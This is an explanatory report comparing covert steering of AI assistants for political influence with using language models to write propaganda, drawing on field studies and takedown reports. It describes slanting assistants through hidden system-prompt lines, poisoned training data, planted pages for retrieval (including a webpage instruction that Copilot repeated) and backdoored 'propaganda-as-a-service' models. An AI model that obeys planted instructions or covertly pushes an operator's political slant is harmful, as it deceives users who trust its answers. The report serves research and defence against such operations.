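# Covertly steering AI assistants for political influence, compared with generating propaganda directly

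## Two ways to use AI for influence, and how to compare them

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it. States run these operations against foreign publics and their own citizens, and parties, companies and firms for hire run them too. An operator can use artificial intelligence in two ways. One is to have a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text) write propaganda, which somebody must then distribute to readers. The other is to try to slant the answers people get from an assistant, which is a chatbot built on a language model that people use for general questions and tasks, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok.

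Definitions differ on whether the message has to be false. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) counts any covert or deceptive effort to influence a target audience's opinions as an influence operation, whether or not its content is true and whoever runs it. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) defines information manipulation more narrowly, requiring false or knowingly distorted information and a political intention to cause harm. The wider definition suits a comparison that includes assistants, because an assistant's answer can mislead with accurate facts if it omits inconvenient ones.

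An influence operation may try to persuade people, stir those who already agree into action, or draw attention away from an awkward story. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, used Facebook to organise protests and counter-protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston, as Goldstein and colleagues recount. In 2020 Facebook suspended fake personas that targeted Brazil's own public and had links to Brazilian lawmakers and President Jair Bolsonaro.

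### How an assistant produces an answer, and where someone can slant it

A developer first trains the model on text, much of it from the web, until it predicts well how a passage continues. The developer then trains it further on example answers and ratings of answers so that it follows instructions. The text a model learns from before release is called its training data, and it affects every later answer, including which facts the model can state and which name it uses for a disputed territory. When someone uses the finished assistant, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the assistant's operator that users normally do not see. For many questions, the assistant also searches the web and bases its answer on the pages it finds, which is called retrieval.

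Someone could slant an assistant's answers through its training data, system prompt or retrieval, but not everyone has access to all three. The company that runs the assistant does. It can select the training text or reward answers with the preferred tone, which is slow but hard for outsiders to notice. It can add a sentence to the system prompt, which changes the answers every user gets almost at once, and remove it just as fast. It can also favour some websites in retrieval and block others. An outsider cannot change the system prompt without a break-in or an accomplice on the staff, and can only publish text in the hope that a developer will collect it for training or that the assistant will find it in a search.

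Steering an assistant through the pages it retrieves may take little effort. According to Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, put a line on his own website asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Microsoft's Copilot then included the claim in its answers about him. However, few other pages about Riedl competed with his own. Researchers call a topic a data void if reliable sources have published so little on it that a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

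Suppose a town will soon vote on whether to build a new port. A consultant for the port's backers has a model write four hundred comments from imaginary residents and posts them on local forums. This is direct generation, which means using a model to produce propaganda that the operator must then distribute. Covert steering means slanting an assistant's answers towards a political end without telling its users. If the company behind an assistant has invested in the port and adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to stress jobs and skip the flood study, that is owner steering. The term also covers steering by a government with power over the company. If the consultant publishes two dozen pages in the style of local news for assistants to find, that is outsider steering. Covert steering does not include an accidental lean that an assistant's makers never noticed, or a campaign's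 own chatbot that openly argues for the port.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of slanting a model that other people use is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) described "propaganda-as-a-service", in which models behave normally until a chosen name appears in the input, then slant their output in a chosen direction. They observed that many tasks have more than one acceptable answer. Two people can summarise the same article about a politician, one warmly and one coldly, without either making a mistake. A model biased towards warm summaries can therefore still do well on the usual accuracy tests, as theirs largely did.

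They also described two uses for such a model, one for direct generation and one for covert steering. In what they call a platform attack, the propagandist generates slanted text and posts it on social media. In a supply-chain attack, the propagandist inserts the model, or text it generated, into the process someone else uses to build their own model.

Goldstein and colleagues, whose report grew out of a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, focused on generating propaganda directly. They wrote that a propagandist needs a capable language model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text can influence. They expected models to make propaganda cheaper to produce and harder to spot, because a model can word each message differently and so avoid the copied text that often gives a campaign away. They also foresaw chatbots that would try to persuade people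 one to one, but as a new tactic in the propagandist's own campaign.

Attention turned to other people's assistants in February 2025, when the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) introduced the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text meant to shape what large language models (LLMs) say. The report examined the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state and allied content in many languages and have few human readers. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the sites' most likely audience was automated because they published so much and were hard to use. It allowed for other motives, such as saturating the web or making a claim familiar through repetition, and added that the network was "not necessarily effective".

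Leaked Russian documents are further evidence of intent. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*, they set the goal of an "alternative information ecosystem" that would also shape what AI systems later "know" about the war in Ukraine. Whether such efforts succeed is more disputed. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and reported further signs that models had absorbed it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small-scale analysis, found little evidence of grooming and suggested data voids as an explanation for chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites.

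By September 2026 the argument had moved from what assistants are trained on to what they retrieve. Miller (2026) writes in *AI Manipulation* that propagandists once treated AI only as a tool for making propaganda but now treat it as the target, and try to influence what assistants find in a live search. Miller, Perry and Devine call this RAG poisoning in *GEO for Geopolitics*, after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from search results. A page planted for retrieval can work as soon as a search engine lists it, while text planted for training has no effect until a developer trains another model on it.

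### The case for steering, and the case against

A propagandist who has cheaply generated a thousand good posts still has to find accounts to publish them and people to read them. Covertly steering an AI assistant could provide both the channel and the audience.

An experiment with openly political chatbots gives an idea of how valuable an existing audience is. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 8,253 people saw a paid Meta advertisement for a conversation with a chatbot. This led to 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, fewer than one for every hundred people who saw the advertisement. The study estimates that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for human persuaders. This comparison favors the chatbot because it assumes that chatbots work as well in the field as in a survey experiment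 and uses the lowest expert estimate of how well humans do. Even so, the difficulty of recruiting people limits how far the method can grow, a problem that an assistant with millions of users does not have.

A slanted answer also benefits from whatever trust the user already has in the assistant, which a stranger's post lacks. The user sees fewer alternatives too, because an assistant gives one answer while a web search returns pages of results. "You don't see anything beyond what the system shows you," Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard told Communications of the ACM.

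Steering also doesn't require a stock of fake accounts, which platforms hunt for and close. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) notes that maintaining these accounts often costs more than producing the content.

The main difficulty with steering is that the user chooses the subject. A propagandist can push a post about the port into the feeds of people who have never thought about it, but a slant in an assistant's answers about the port only reaches people who ask about it.

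Operators also have limited control over what an assistant says, especially if they are outsiders. A model writes a new answer each time, so the same instruction or planted page may produce propaganda in one conversation and a fair summary in the next. Outsiders also depend on a company that does not want the planted pages and can drop a whole domain from its search results once someone reports it. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, argues that covert operators have reason to avoid commercially hosted models even for writing, because the host may discover them or cut them off. Operators who plant text for a commercial assistant cannot avoid relying on its host.

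Exposure also does more harm to an assistant's owner than to someone running fake accounts, which are disposable. The assistant is a product under the company's name, and any journalist or competitor can question it and publish the answers. If a political slant is discovered, customers have reason to doubt the assistant's answers on tax and medicine as well. A government that can force the company to cooperate and has no free press to fear risks less, and an outsider risks only the web pages it used to influence the assistant.

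### A formula for the comparison

These arguments pull in different directions, and multiplication is a simple way to set them against each other. For steering:

total effect = users × share who raise the topic × share of those answers that carry the slant × effect per slanted answer × share of the effect that lasts

For direct generation:

total effect = real views × effect per view × share of the effect that lasts

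Real views exclude those from the operation's own accounts and other bots. Effect is the average change in people's attitudes compared with what they would have thought after an ordinary answer, or without the post. Researchers usually report it in points on a 100-point scale or in standard deviations (SD), which measure the change relative to how much attitudes vary within the group, so that different studies can be compared.

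The table gives a worked example of a national referendum in a country where ten million people use the same assistant. Every input is an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic. The total is in person-points, where one person-point is one person moved by one point on the 100-point scale.

| Assumed input | Owner steering | Outsider steering | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10 million | – |
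| Share who raise the topic | 2% | 2% | – |
| Share of those answers that carry the slant | 90% | 5% | – |
| Slanted answers, or real views | 180,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Effect of each, in points | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total, in person-points | 180,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

On these numbers, the owner of the assistant does better than the propagandist with a million views, and the outsider does worse. This ranking is fragile because the inputs multiply. Doubling any one of them doubles the total, so the most important input is the one that could be off by the largest factor. An effect of 2 points might really be 1 or 4, but the share of users who raise the topic could plausibly be 0.1% for a dull constitutional amendment and 10% for a war, which would change the owner's total from 9,000 to 900,000 person-points. The owner and the propagandist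 tie when a little under 0.6% of users raise the topic.

For an outsider, the share of answers that carry the slant is just as uncertain. At 1%, the total falls to 2,000 person-points, and matching direct generation would take 25%. A higher share also often means fewer people asking, because planted pages have their best chance in data voids, and many of those are topics that hardly anyone asks about. Breaking news is an exception, because many people may ask an assistant about it before reliable sources have published much.

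The effect of direct generation likewise depends on the number of real views. Ten thousand views would yield 500 person-points, and ten million would yield 500,000. The comparison therefore depends more on how many people see the message than on how much it persuades each of them.

The formula counts only one question per user. It does not account for people passing on what they have read, or for the slant being discovered. If the slant became public and users turned against the cause the assistant was promoting, the owner could end up with a negative total.

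### What generated propaganda costs

Musser's cost model dates from August 2023, so its prices are outdated, but it shows what the money is spent on. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations to estimate that writers earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produce 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, a human-written post costs about $0.44 on average. A language model of the time could generate one for $0.0006 to $0.024.

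Most operators would not want to publish such output unread, so Musser also priced a team in which the model drafts and a person approves. The team is cheaper than a human writer when

(w / (αL) + IC) / p < w / L

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour. The factor α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post, IC is the computing cost of a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. At the midpoints of the ranges, the wage is $5.47, a person writes 15 posts an hour and reviews drafts six times as fast, and each draft costs one cent in computing. A human writer then costs about 36 cents a post. If three in four drafts are usable, the team costs about 9 cents a post.

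Over the full ranges, using the model starts to save money when roughly one draft in four is usable. If three in four are usable, it saves about $3 million over ten million posts, with a 95% interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is a realistic number for a state. Musser estimates from Twitter's releases that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each passed it by the end of 2021.

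Musser also asked whether a provider could deter propagandists by monitoring what customers generate. If propagandists had no other model to use, a 4% chance of detection per output would be enough to make them go back to human writers. If they could switch to a slightly worse model that anyone can download, monitoring would add at most about $740,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

Downloadable models have since become good enough to make that switch easy. Olejnik ran four small models on ordinary hardware and gave them eight political personas, invented characters with a set ideology and tone. The personas replied to 180 Reddit threads in two settings, producing 11,520 replies and no refusals. The replies kept to their personas well, with median scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, though one of the four models did all the scoring, including of its own replies. Olejnik did not test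 whether anyone found the replies convincing, so the result shows only that the models can produce them. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, goes further and describes a persuasion campaign that could run on a single laptop at minimal cost.

*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how hard machine-made misinformation is to verify, gives prices from September 2026. The cheapest models in the benchmark produce a false article for about 0.1 cents, while checking it with an automated fact-checker costs more than 20 cents. An operator can generate about 440 articles for the price of one human-written post in Musser's model.

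By these figures, writing for the referendum example looks almost free. If each post draws ten real readers, which is again an assumption, a million views require 100,000 posts. At Musser's midpoints, those posts would cost about $36,000 from human writers and about $9,000 from a drafting-and-reviewing team. A cheap model whose output nobody reads before posting would cost about $100. These totals exclude the accounts, advertising and other effort needed to turn posts into views, which make up most of the remaining expense.

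Cheap text helps an outsider who wants to steer an assistant just as much, because the pages they plant are also generated. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the Pravda network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year. Writing that many from scratch would cost about $3,600 at 0.1 cents each. Getting an assistant to pick up the pages is the scarcer skill, and a legal industry already sells it to brands as generative engine optimisation. Miller counts more than 50 such companies and puts the market at $1.01 billion in 2025.

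Owner steering is cheap for the few who already own an assistant or can give orders to a company that does, because adding a line to a system prompt costs almost nothing. Building an assistant that millions of people use is expensive, and hardly anyone would do it for propaganda alone. Even for direct generation, Musser found that training a model from scratch would be worth the cost only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts.

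### Six criteria

The two methods can be compared on six criteria. One is reach, the number of real people who encounter the message. A common measure of reach for influence operations on social media is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It sorts operations into six categories by how far they have spread beyond their own accounts. Another criterion is effect, the change in attitude per person reached. A third is the money and labour the operator spends, together with what the operator stands to lose if the operation is exposed.

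Control is the operator's ability to decide what the message contains, who receives it and when it stops. Secrecy means both that users don't notice the slant and that investigators can't trace it to its source. An operation may achieve only one of these. Durability is how long the changed opinion lasts and how long the operator can keep using the channel. The opinion may fade within weeks, and the channel may close even sooner if a platform removes the accounts or a developer changes the assistant.

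## Field studies of what propaganda does to opinion

Steering an assistant benefits a propagandist only if it shifts opinion further, or more cheaply, than ordinary propaganda does. The effect of ordinary propaganda is hard to measure because the cleanest test, sending troll posts to randomly chosen voters, would be unethical. Researchers have instead studied operations that platforms had already exposed and checked whether the people who encountered them changed their minds.

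### Russian accounts on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,496 Americans through the 2016 presidential campaign. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April and late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. They also shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect about 1.2 billion posts from everyone the respondents followed and pick out those from accounts that Twitter later linked to the Internet Research Agency.

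The agency's posts reached many people, but the typical person had very little exposure to them. The researchers estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election. But 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median feed contained none from the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, received about nine times as many posts from these accounts as Democrats or independents did.

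The researchers then compared each person's answers in April and October on eight policy issues, such as the border wall with Mexico, and on ideology. They also compared how far apart each person placed the two candidates. People with many Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart. The best estimate was that exposure reduced support for Trump in the vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

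Eady and colleagues also calculated how large an effect their data could exclude, since failing to find an effect does not prove there was none. For 17 of the 18 attitude measures, they could rule out effects above 0.2 SD, which excludes mass conversion but not a modest shift. The top of the interval for the vote is 0.78 points, about the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. However, only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of that size among Twitter users would have moved the whole electorate by much less.

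An earlier and narrower test also found no effect. In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats twice, a month apart, in late 2017. Twitter records showed who had interacted with the agency's accounts, for instance by liking a post or following someone who mentioned one of them. About 19% had done so at some point. But a before-and-after comparison requires people whose first contact fell between the two surveys, and the main analysis had only 44 of them, compared with 1,106 people who had no contact.

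None of the six outcomes changed detectably, including how warmly people felt towards the other party, whether they would mind a relative marrying one of its members, and how many political accounts they followed. Analyses that counted more people as exposed gave the same result. With 44 people and one month, the main comparison could easily have missed a small effect. The study is more informative about who interacts with trolls. The people most likely to do so already followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side.

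### The benchmark from political advertising

These results seem less surprising given research on open campaigning, where researchers can assign messages at random. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted television advertisements on immigration and LGBTQ policy moved viewers by about 0.01 standard deviations. They also cite a meta-analysis of campaign advertising that estimated a change in vote choice of 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Bail and colleagues cite another meta-analysis that put the average effect of political campaigning at exactly zero. They argue that if American campaigns struggle to persuade American voters, foreigners writing anonymously in a second language should find it even harder.

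If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, the television advertisements moved viewers by about 0.3 points, while the Twitter study could rule out only effects above 6 points. The Twitter study therefore could not distinguish an operation that had no effect from one that was several times as effective as television advertising. The case for a near-zero effect depends as much on the advertising research as on the studies of Russian trolls.

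The referendum example assumed that each view of a generated post moves a reader by 0.1 points and that half of the effect lasts, so a million views came to 50,000 person-points. Anyone who saw the television advertisements more than three times moved by less than 0.1 points per viewing. If each view of a post moved a reader by only 0.01 points, direct generation would yield 5,000 person-points from the same million views, less than even the outsider's 10,000. But the outsider's total depends on an assumed 2 points per slanted answer, which needs its own evidence.

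### A propaganda site before and after AI

People wrote the Twitter posts, and a model might have written better ones. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a rare case in which researchers could observe a real operation before and after it started using a language model. DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. It belonged to a Russian operation that the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed in December 2023. Until that September, its operators mostly copied articles from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From 20 September, they had a language model rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media.

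The researchers could date the change because the operators published some of the model's notes by mistake. One note named OpenAI's GPT-3 as the author. Others revealed its instructions, such as favouring Republicans or taking a cynical tone about NATO. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

Among 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, daily output after the switch to AI was 2.4 times as high as before. The researchers used a busy earlier period as the baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Their measure of topic diversity, which is higher when text is spread more evenly over many topics, also rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Some of this rise may have come from the new choice of sources, or from the change in the news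 after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October.

Wack and colleagues tested persuasiveness in a survey experiment with 880 American adults, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. AI therefore let the operators publish more articles with no measurable loss of quality. Because participants were given the articles to read, the experiment cannot show how many real readers DC Weekly had or whether it changed their views.

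Musser's cost estimates compare a model with paid writers, but DC Weekly's operators had been copying articles, which was already almost free. The model let them reword the articles so that searching for the text no longer led to the original, and put their own slant on mainstream news.

### A large effect in a Russian survey

Some studies find large effects. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup (2023), in *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin’s propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion*, surveyed 4,144 Russians in February and March 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Each read a short invented news item about Georgia or Latvia. Support for using military force against the country was 8% among those who read that it had changed the colour of its passports, and 40% among those who read that its leaders had called Russians weak and funded long-range missiles near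 the border. Adding a statement from President Vladimir Putin that this was a direct threat raised support to 48%, and to 59% among his supporters.

Not every provocation led many people to support force. Only 13% did so after reading that the country had restricted the teaching of Russian in primary schools. A statement from Putin that the events were no direct threat barely changed overall support for force.

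This was a survey experiment with a single short text, so it is weak evidence of what months of state television do to people. The respondents answered straight after reading, and nobody contradicted the story. The experiment measures how people react to a threat if they believe it exists, and propaganda often fails to convince them that it does. Krishnarajan and Tolstrup cannot say whether the effect would last.

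Russia's media environment may still explain part of the gap between these numbers and the American ones. About 65% of Russians get their information mainly from state-controlled television, according to polls cited in the paper, and the government also controls the most popular newspapers, so a false story can go unchallenged for much longer than it would on American Twitter. A government that slants an assistant while controlling most other sources would have the same advantage, which a foreign operator in an open media system lacks.

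### Can propaganda work without persuading?

Some conclude from the Twitter studies that people exaggerate the danger of influence operations, because the audiences are small and mostly agree with the message already. Exaggerating the danger can also do harm. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, quote a warning in *Foreign Affairs* that a fixation on foreign disinformation can make people see dissenters as mouthpieces for foreign spies. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to distrust the election.

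The other camp holds that attitudes and votes are the wrong things to measure. Hoyle and Šlerka (2024), in *Cause for concern*, a working paper from a European centre for countering hybrid threats, see continuing success in the Kremlin's campaigns. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Authoritarian Propaganda*, review research on authoritarian states and distinguish persuasion from three other functions. Propaganda can signal power, since even a slogan nobody believes shows that the regime can make everyone repeat it. It can change what people think others believe. Officials can also use it to send messages to their superiors. These functions make most sense at home, where the regime has power over its audience, whereas American voters have little reason to fear the Kremlin.

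Propaganda is better suited to other aims. An operator may want to flood a conversation until other voices are hard to find, and Wack and colleagues point out that this content does not have to be credible. An operator may also want to set the agenda, or change which subjects people discuss. *Paths to Influence* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) had already described influence operations as attempts to change how prominent an idea is, and the 2026 study measures that change.

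Warren and colleagues examined Storm-1516, the Russian campaign that had used DC Weekly. Between July 2023 and December 2024, it released 11 false stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife supposedly bought, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. The stories were easy to track because almost nobody had previously mentioned Zelensky and a Bugatti together, for example. The researchers counted posts on X and compared each story's share of all posts about the couple with its share in the previous four weeks.

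That share rose from almost nothing to about 7.6% in the first week, or some 40,000 posts at the average volume of 75,000 posts a day about the couple. The increase shrank to about one percentage point in the second week and was soon too small to detect. The stories also made accusations of corruption more common overall, rather than just replacing older versions. In a sample of 40,000 posts classified by a language model, the share that alleged or implied corruption rose from about 10% to 17% in the week of a release, then fell back. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often quickly, but only 0.3% of the posts debunked the corruption claims.

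Linvill called this a share "any marketing company would celebrate" in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, a Tech Policy Press interview published in December (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The effect on one week's conversation was large, but over the full 78 weeks the 11 stories added only about one corruption post to every hundred posts about Zelensky. The study did not measure whether anyone thought worse of him, or how many of the people posting already disliked him.

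Assistants are poorly suited to agenda-setting, because someone who has never heard of the Bugatti will not ask about it. But the stories also led people to search for more information. Google searches that combined Zelensky with one of the invented purchases rose by 5.3 percentage points as a share of searches about him in the first week, and by 2.5 points in the second. People can ask an assistant the same questions, and a story invented a few days earlier is a data void until the fact-checks appear. An operator could therefore use social media to raise a question and planted pages to influence how assistants answer it.

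### Effects that exposure studies miss

Comparing people who saw an operation's posts with people who did not works only if the operation did not influence the second group. Warren and colleagues object that a successful story reaches many people second-hand, from a friend or commentator who retells it in their own words. Those people count as unexposed. If they change their minds too, the difference between the groups shrinks and the comparison understates the operation's effect.

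Timing causes a similar problem. The Internet Research Agency began its English-language work around 2014, so the study of the 2016 election, which took April 2016 as its starting point, could not detect any opinions the agency had already shifted. A month-long study is even less able to detect slow effects. Both studies also covered only Twitter. Eady and colleagues could not examine images and videos, or the hacking allegedly meant to expose damaging material at useful moments.

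Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, looked for indirect effects by studying days when the agency's staff had holidays that Americans do not. The number of troll posts fell by 35% on those days. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the 2016 election was about one percentage point lower on Russian holidays, and the Democrats' about one point higher. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts, a complete absence of trolling would shift each party's odds by about three points.

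This is the strongest sign in these studies that the trolls affected the race, but it comes from only 15 holidays. Betting odds measure what traders expect voters to do, and in a close race a one-point change in the chance of winning can come from a much smaller change in expected votes. The odds recovered after each holiday, which fits a brief shift in the day's news better than a lasting change of opinion. The researchers found no comparable effect on early odds for the 2020 election, or on an index of the mood of English-language tweets.

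Journalists and officials are even harder to study, because a few of them can matter more than thousands of ordinary users and no survey sample will contain enough of them. Bail told PsyPost (2019) that his study had not examined whether trolls influence the news cycle or public trust. Politicians may respond to a subject just because their supporters seem to be talking about it. Warren and colleagues cite research on Twitter that found legislators more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to lead it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, linked to the false yacht story soon after its release while arguing against funding Ukraine. She may have opposed the funding anyway, in which case the story gave her an argument and an audience of millions without changing her mind.

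## What takedown reports show operators doing

When companies find an influence operation using their products, they often ban its accounts and publish what they saw. These takedown reports are the most direct evidence of how operators use AI day to day, because the companies can observe the operators themselves, while opinion research studies the audience. The reports include figures for views and followers, but almost no evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

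### How a company investigates and rates an operation

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An investigation can start with a user who writes prompts in Russian, hides their location with a VPN and asks for English comments that show no trace of a Russian speaker. Investigators search the web for the text ChatGPT wrote for that user. A match leads them to the account that posted it, and from there to other accounts and websites. Tips from other companies also help, and a lead from Meta started one of the cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*.

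An AI company can read operators' drafts, instructions from their managers and reports to their superiors, which a social network normally wouldn't see. But once an operator copies text out of ChatGPT, OpenAI has to judge the text's reach from public information. It uses the Breakout Scale, which is based on data that outsiders can observe and check (Brookings, *The Breakout Scale*, 2020). Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, is now OpenAI's principal investigator.

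| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians, respond to the story or repeat it |
| 6 | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence |

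The scale rates an operation by where its message has spread, so a single event can decide the rating. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works well for operations that want to go viral and less well for those that do not need wide exposure. Covert steering would be hard to rate because thousands of people could read a slanted answer, each in a private conversation, without producing any public posts for an investigator to count.

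### Fake accounts with few readers

Operations that used ChatGPT to produce content for fake social media accounts mostly reached very few people. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two from China. The operators of one, the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients. They posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. ChatGPT wrote their comments and made comic strips, which fake accounts posted on X with links to real news stories. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and for help editing work reports, one of which discussed how to keep fake Facebook accounts from being detected.

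The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade and technology policy. One of its users called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI put this activity in Category 1 and found that neither campaign spread meaningfully. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the argument over data centres, but it acknowledges that the operators were exploiting worries Americans already had.

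Video did somewhat better. In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI returned to "Stop News", a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company. Its staff gave ChatGPT long Russian texts, asked for video scripts and had them translated into French. They also asked for prompts to use with another company's video generator, and some of the resulting videos had an artificial newsreader. Fifty YouTube videos got about 255,000 views, an average of 5,100 each. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely or cited them in the media, and the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

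If all those views came from real people, they would amount to 12,750 person-points under the referendum example's assumptions, slightly more than the outsider's 10,000. With the much smaller effect suggested by research on television advertising, the total would be 1,275. An operation that OpenAI counts as weak might therefore match an outsider who slants one relevant answer in twenty.

The February report includes a rare case in which tweets from the same model and prompt went out to different audiences. It concerns "Fish Food", OpenAI's name for a group of users connected to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular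 had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed a little, but wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

The same report describes a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement who recorded similar results for a much larger effort. The user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify these numbers, but someone reporting to superiors has more reason to exaggerate success than to hide it.

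### Planted articles and fake institutes

Other operators placed their text in publications that already had readers. In the case OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user who was probably in Russia had ChatGPT write long articles that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. African news websites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline but no credible evidence that Godsin exists, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. One of the operation's Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

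OpenAI rated No Bell at the low end of Category 4 because of the articles. It gave the same rating to "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. That campaign's Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional news sites ran some of its articles. OpenAI placed Fish Food lower, at the top of Category 3, although it had far more followers on social media.

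An Iranian operation used this method for more than a year. OpenAI described it in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and named it "Bogus Bylines". The operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, in roughly a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, dates the earliest article to July 2025 and the latest to October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, draft email pitches to editors and help write internal reports.

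One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, though follower counts are a poor measure of how many people read the planted articles. Editorial approval also varied. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, while one of them posted in a community section of Daily Kos open to anyone. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew little attention and which OpenAI rated Category 2.

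The International Burke Institute put more work into looking respectable. Its website presented it as an expert community in Israel, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the Russian users who had been promoting it and published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* in August 2026. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked under the names of the institute's experts were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The website credited one, taken from the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food science.

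The operators used ChatGPT for a small part of this, to write posts and replies that promoted the website. The site's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and some appear to be machine translations, including one that called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. Most posts had few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3.

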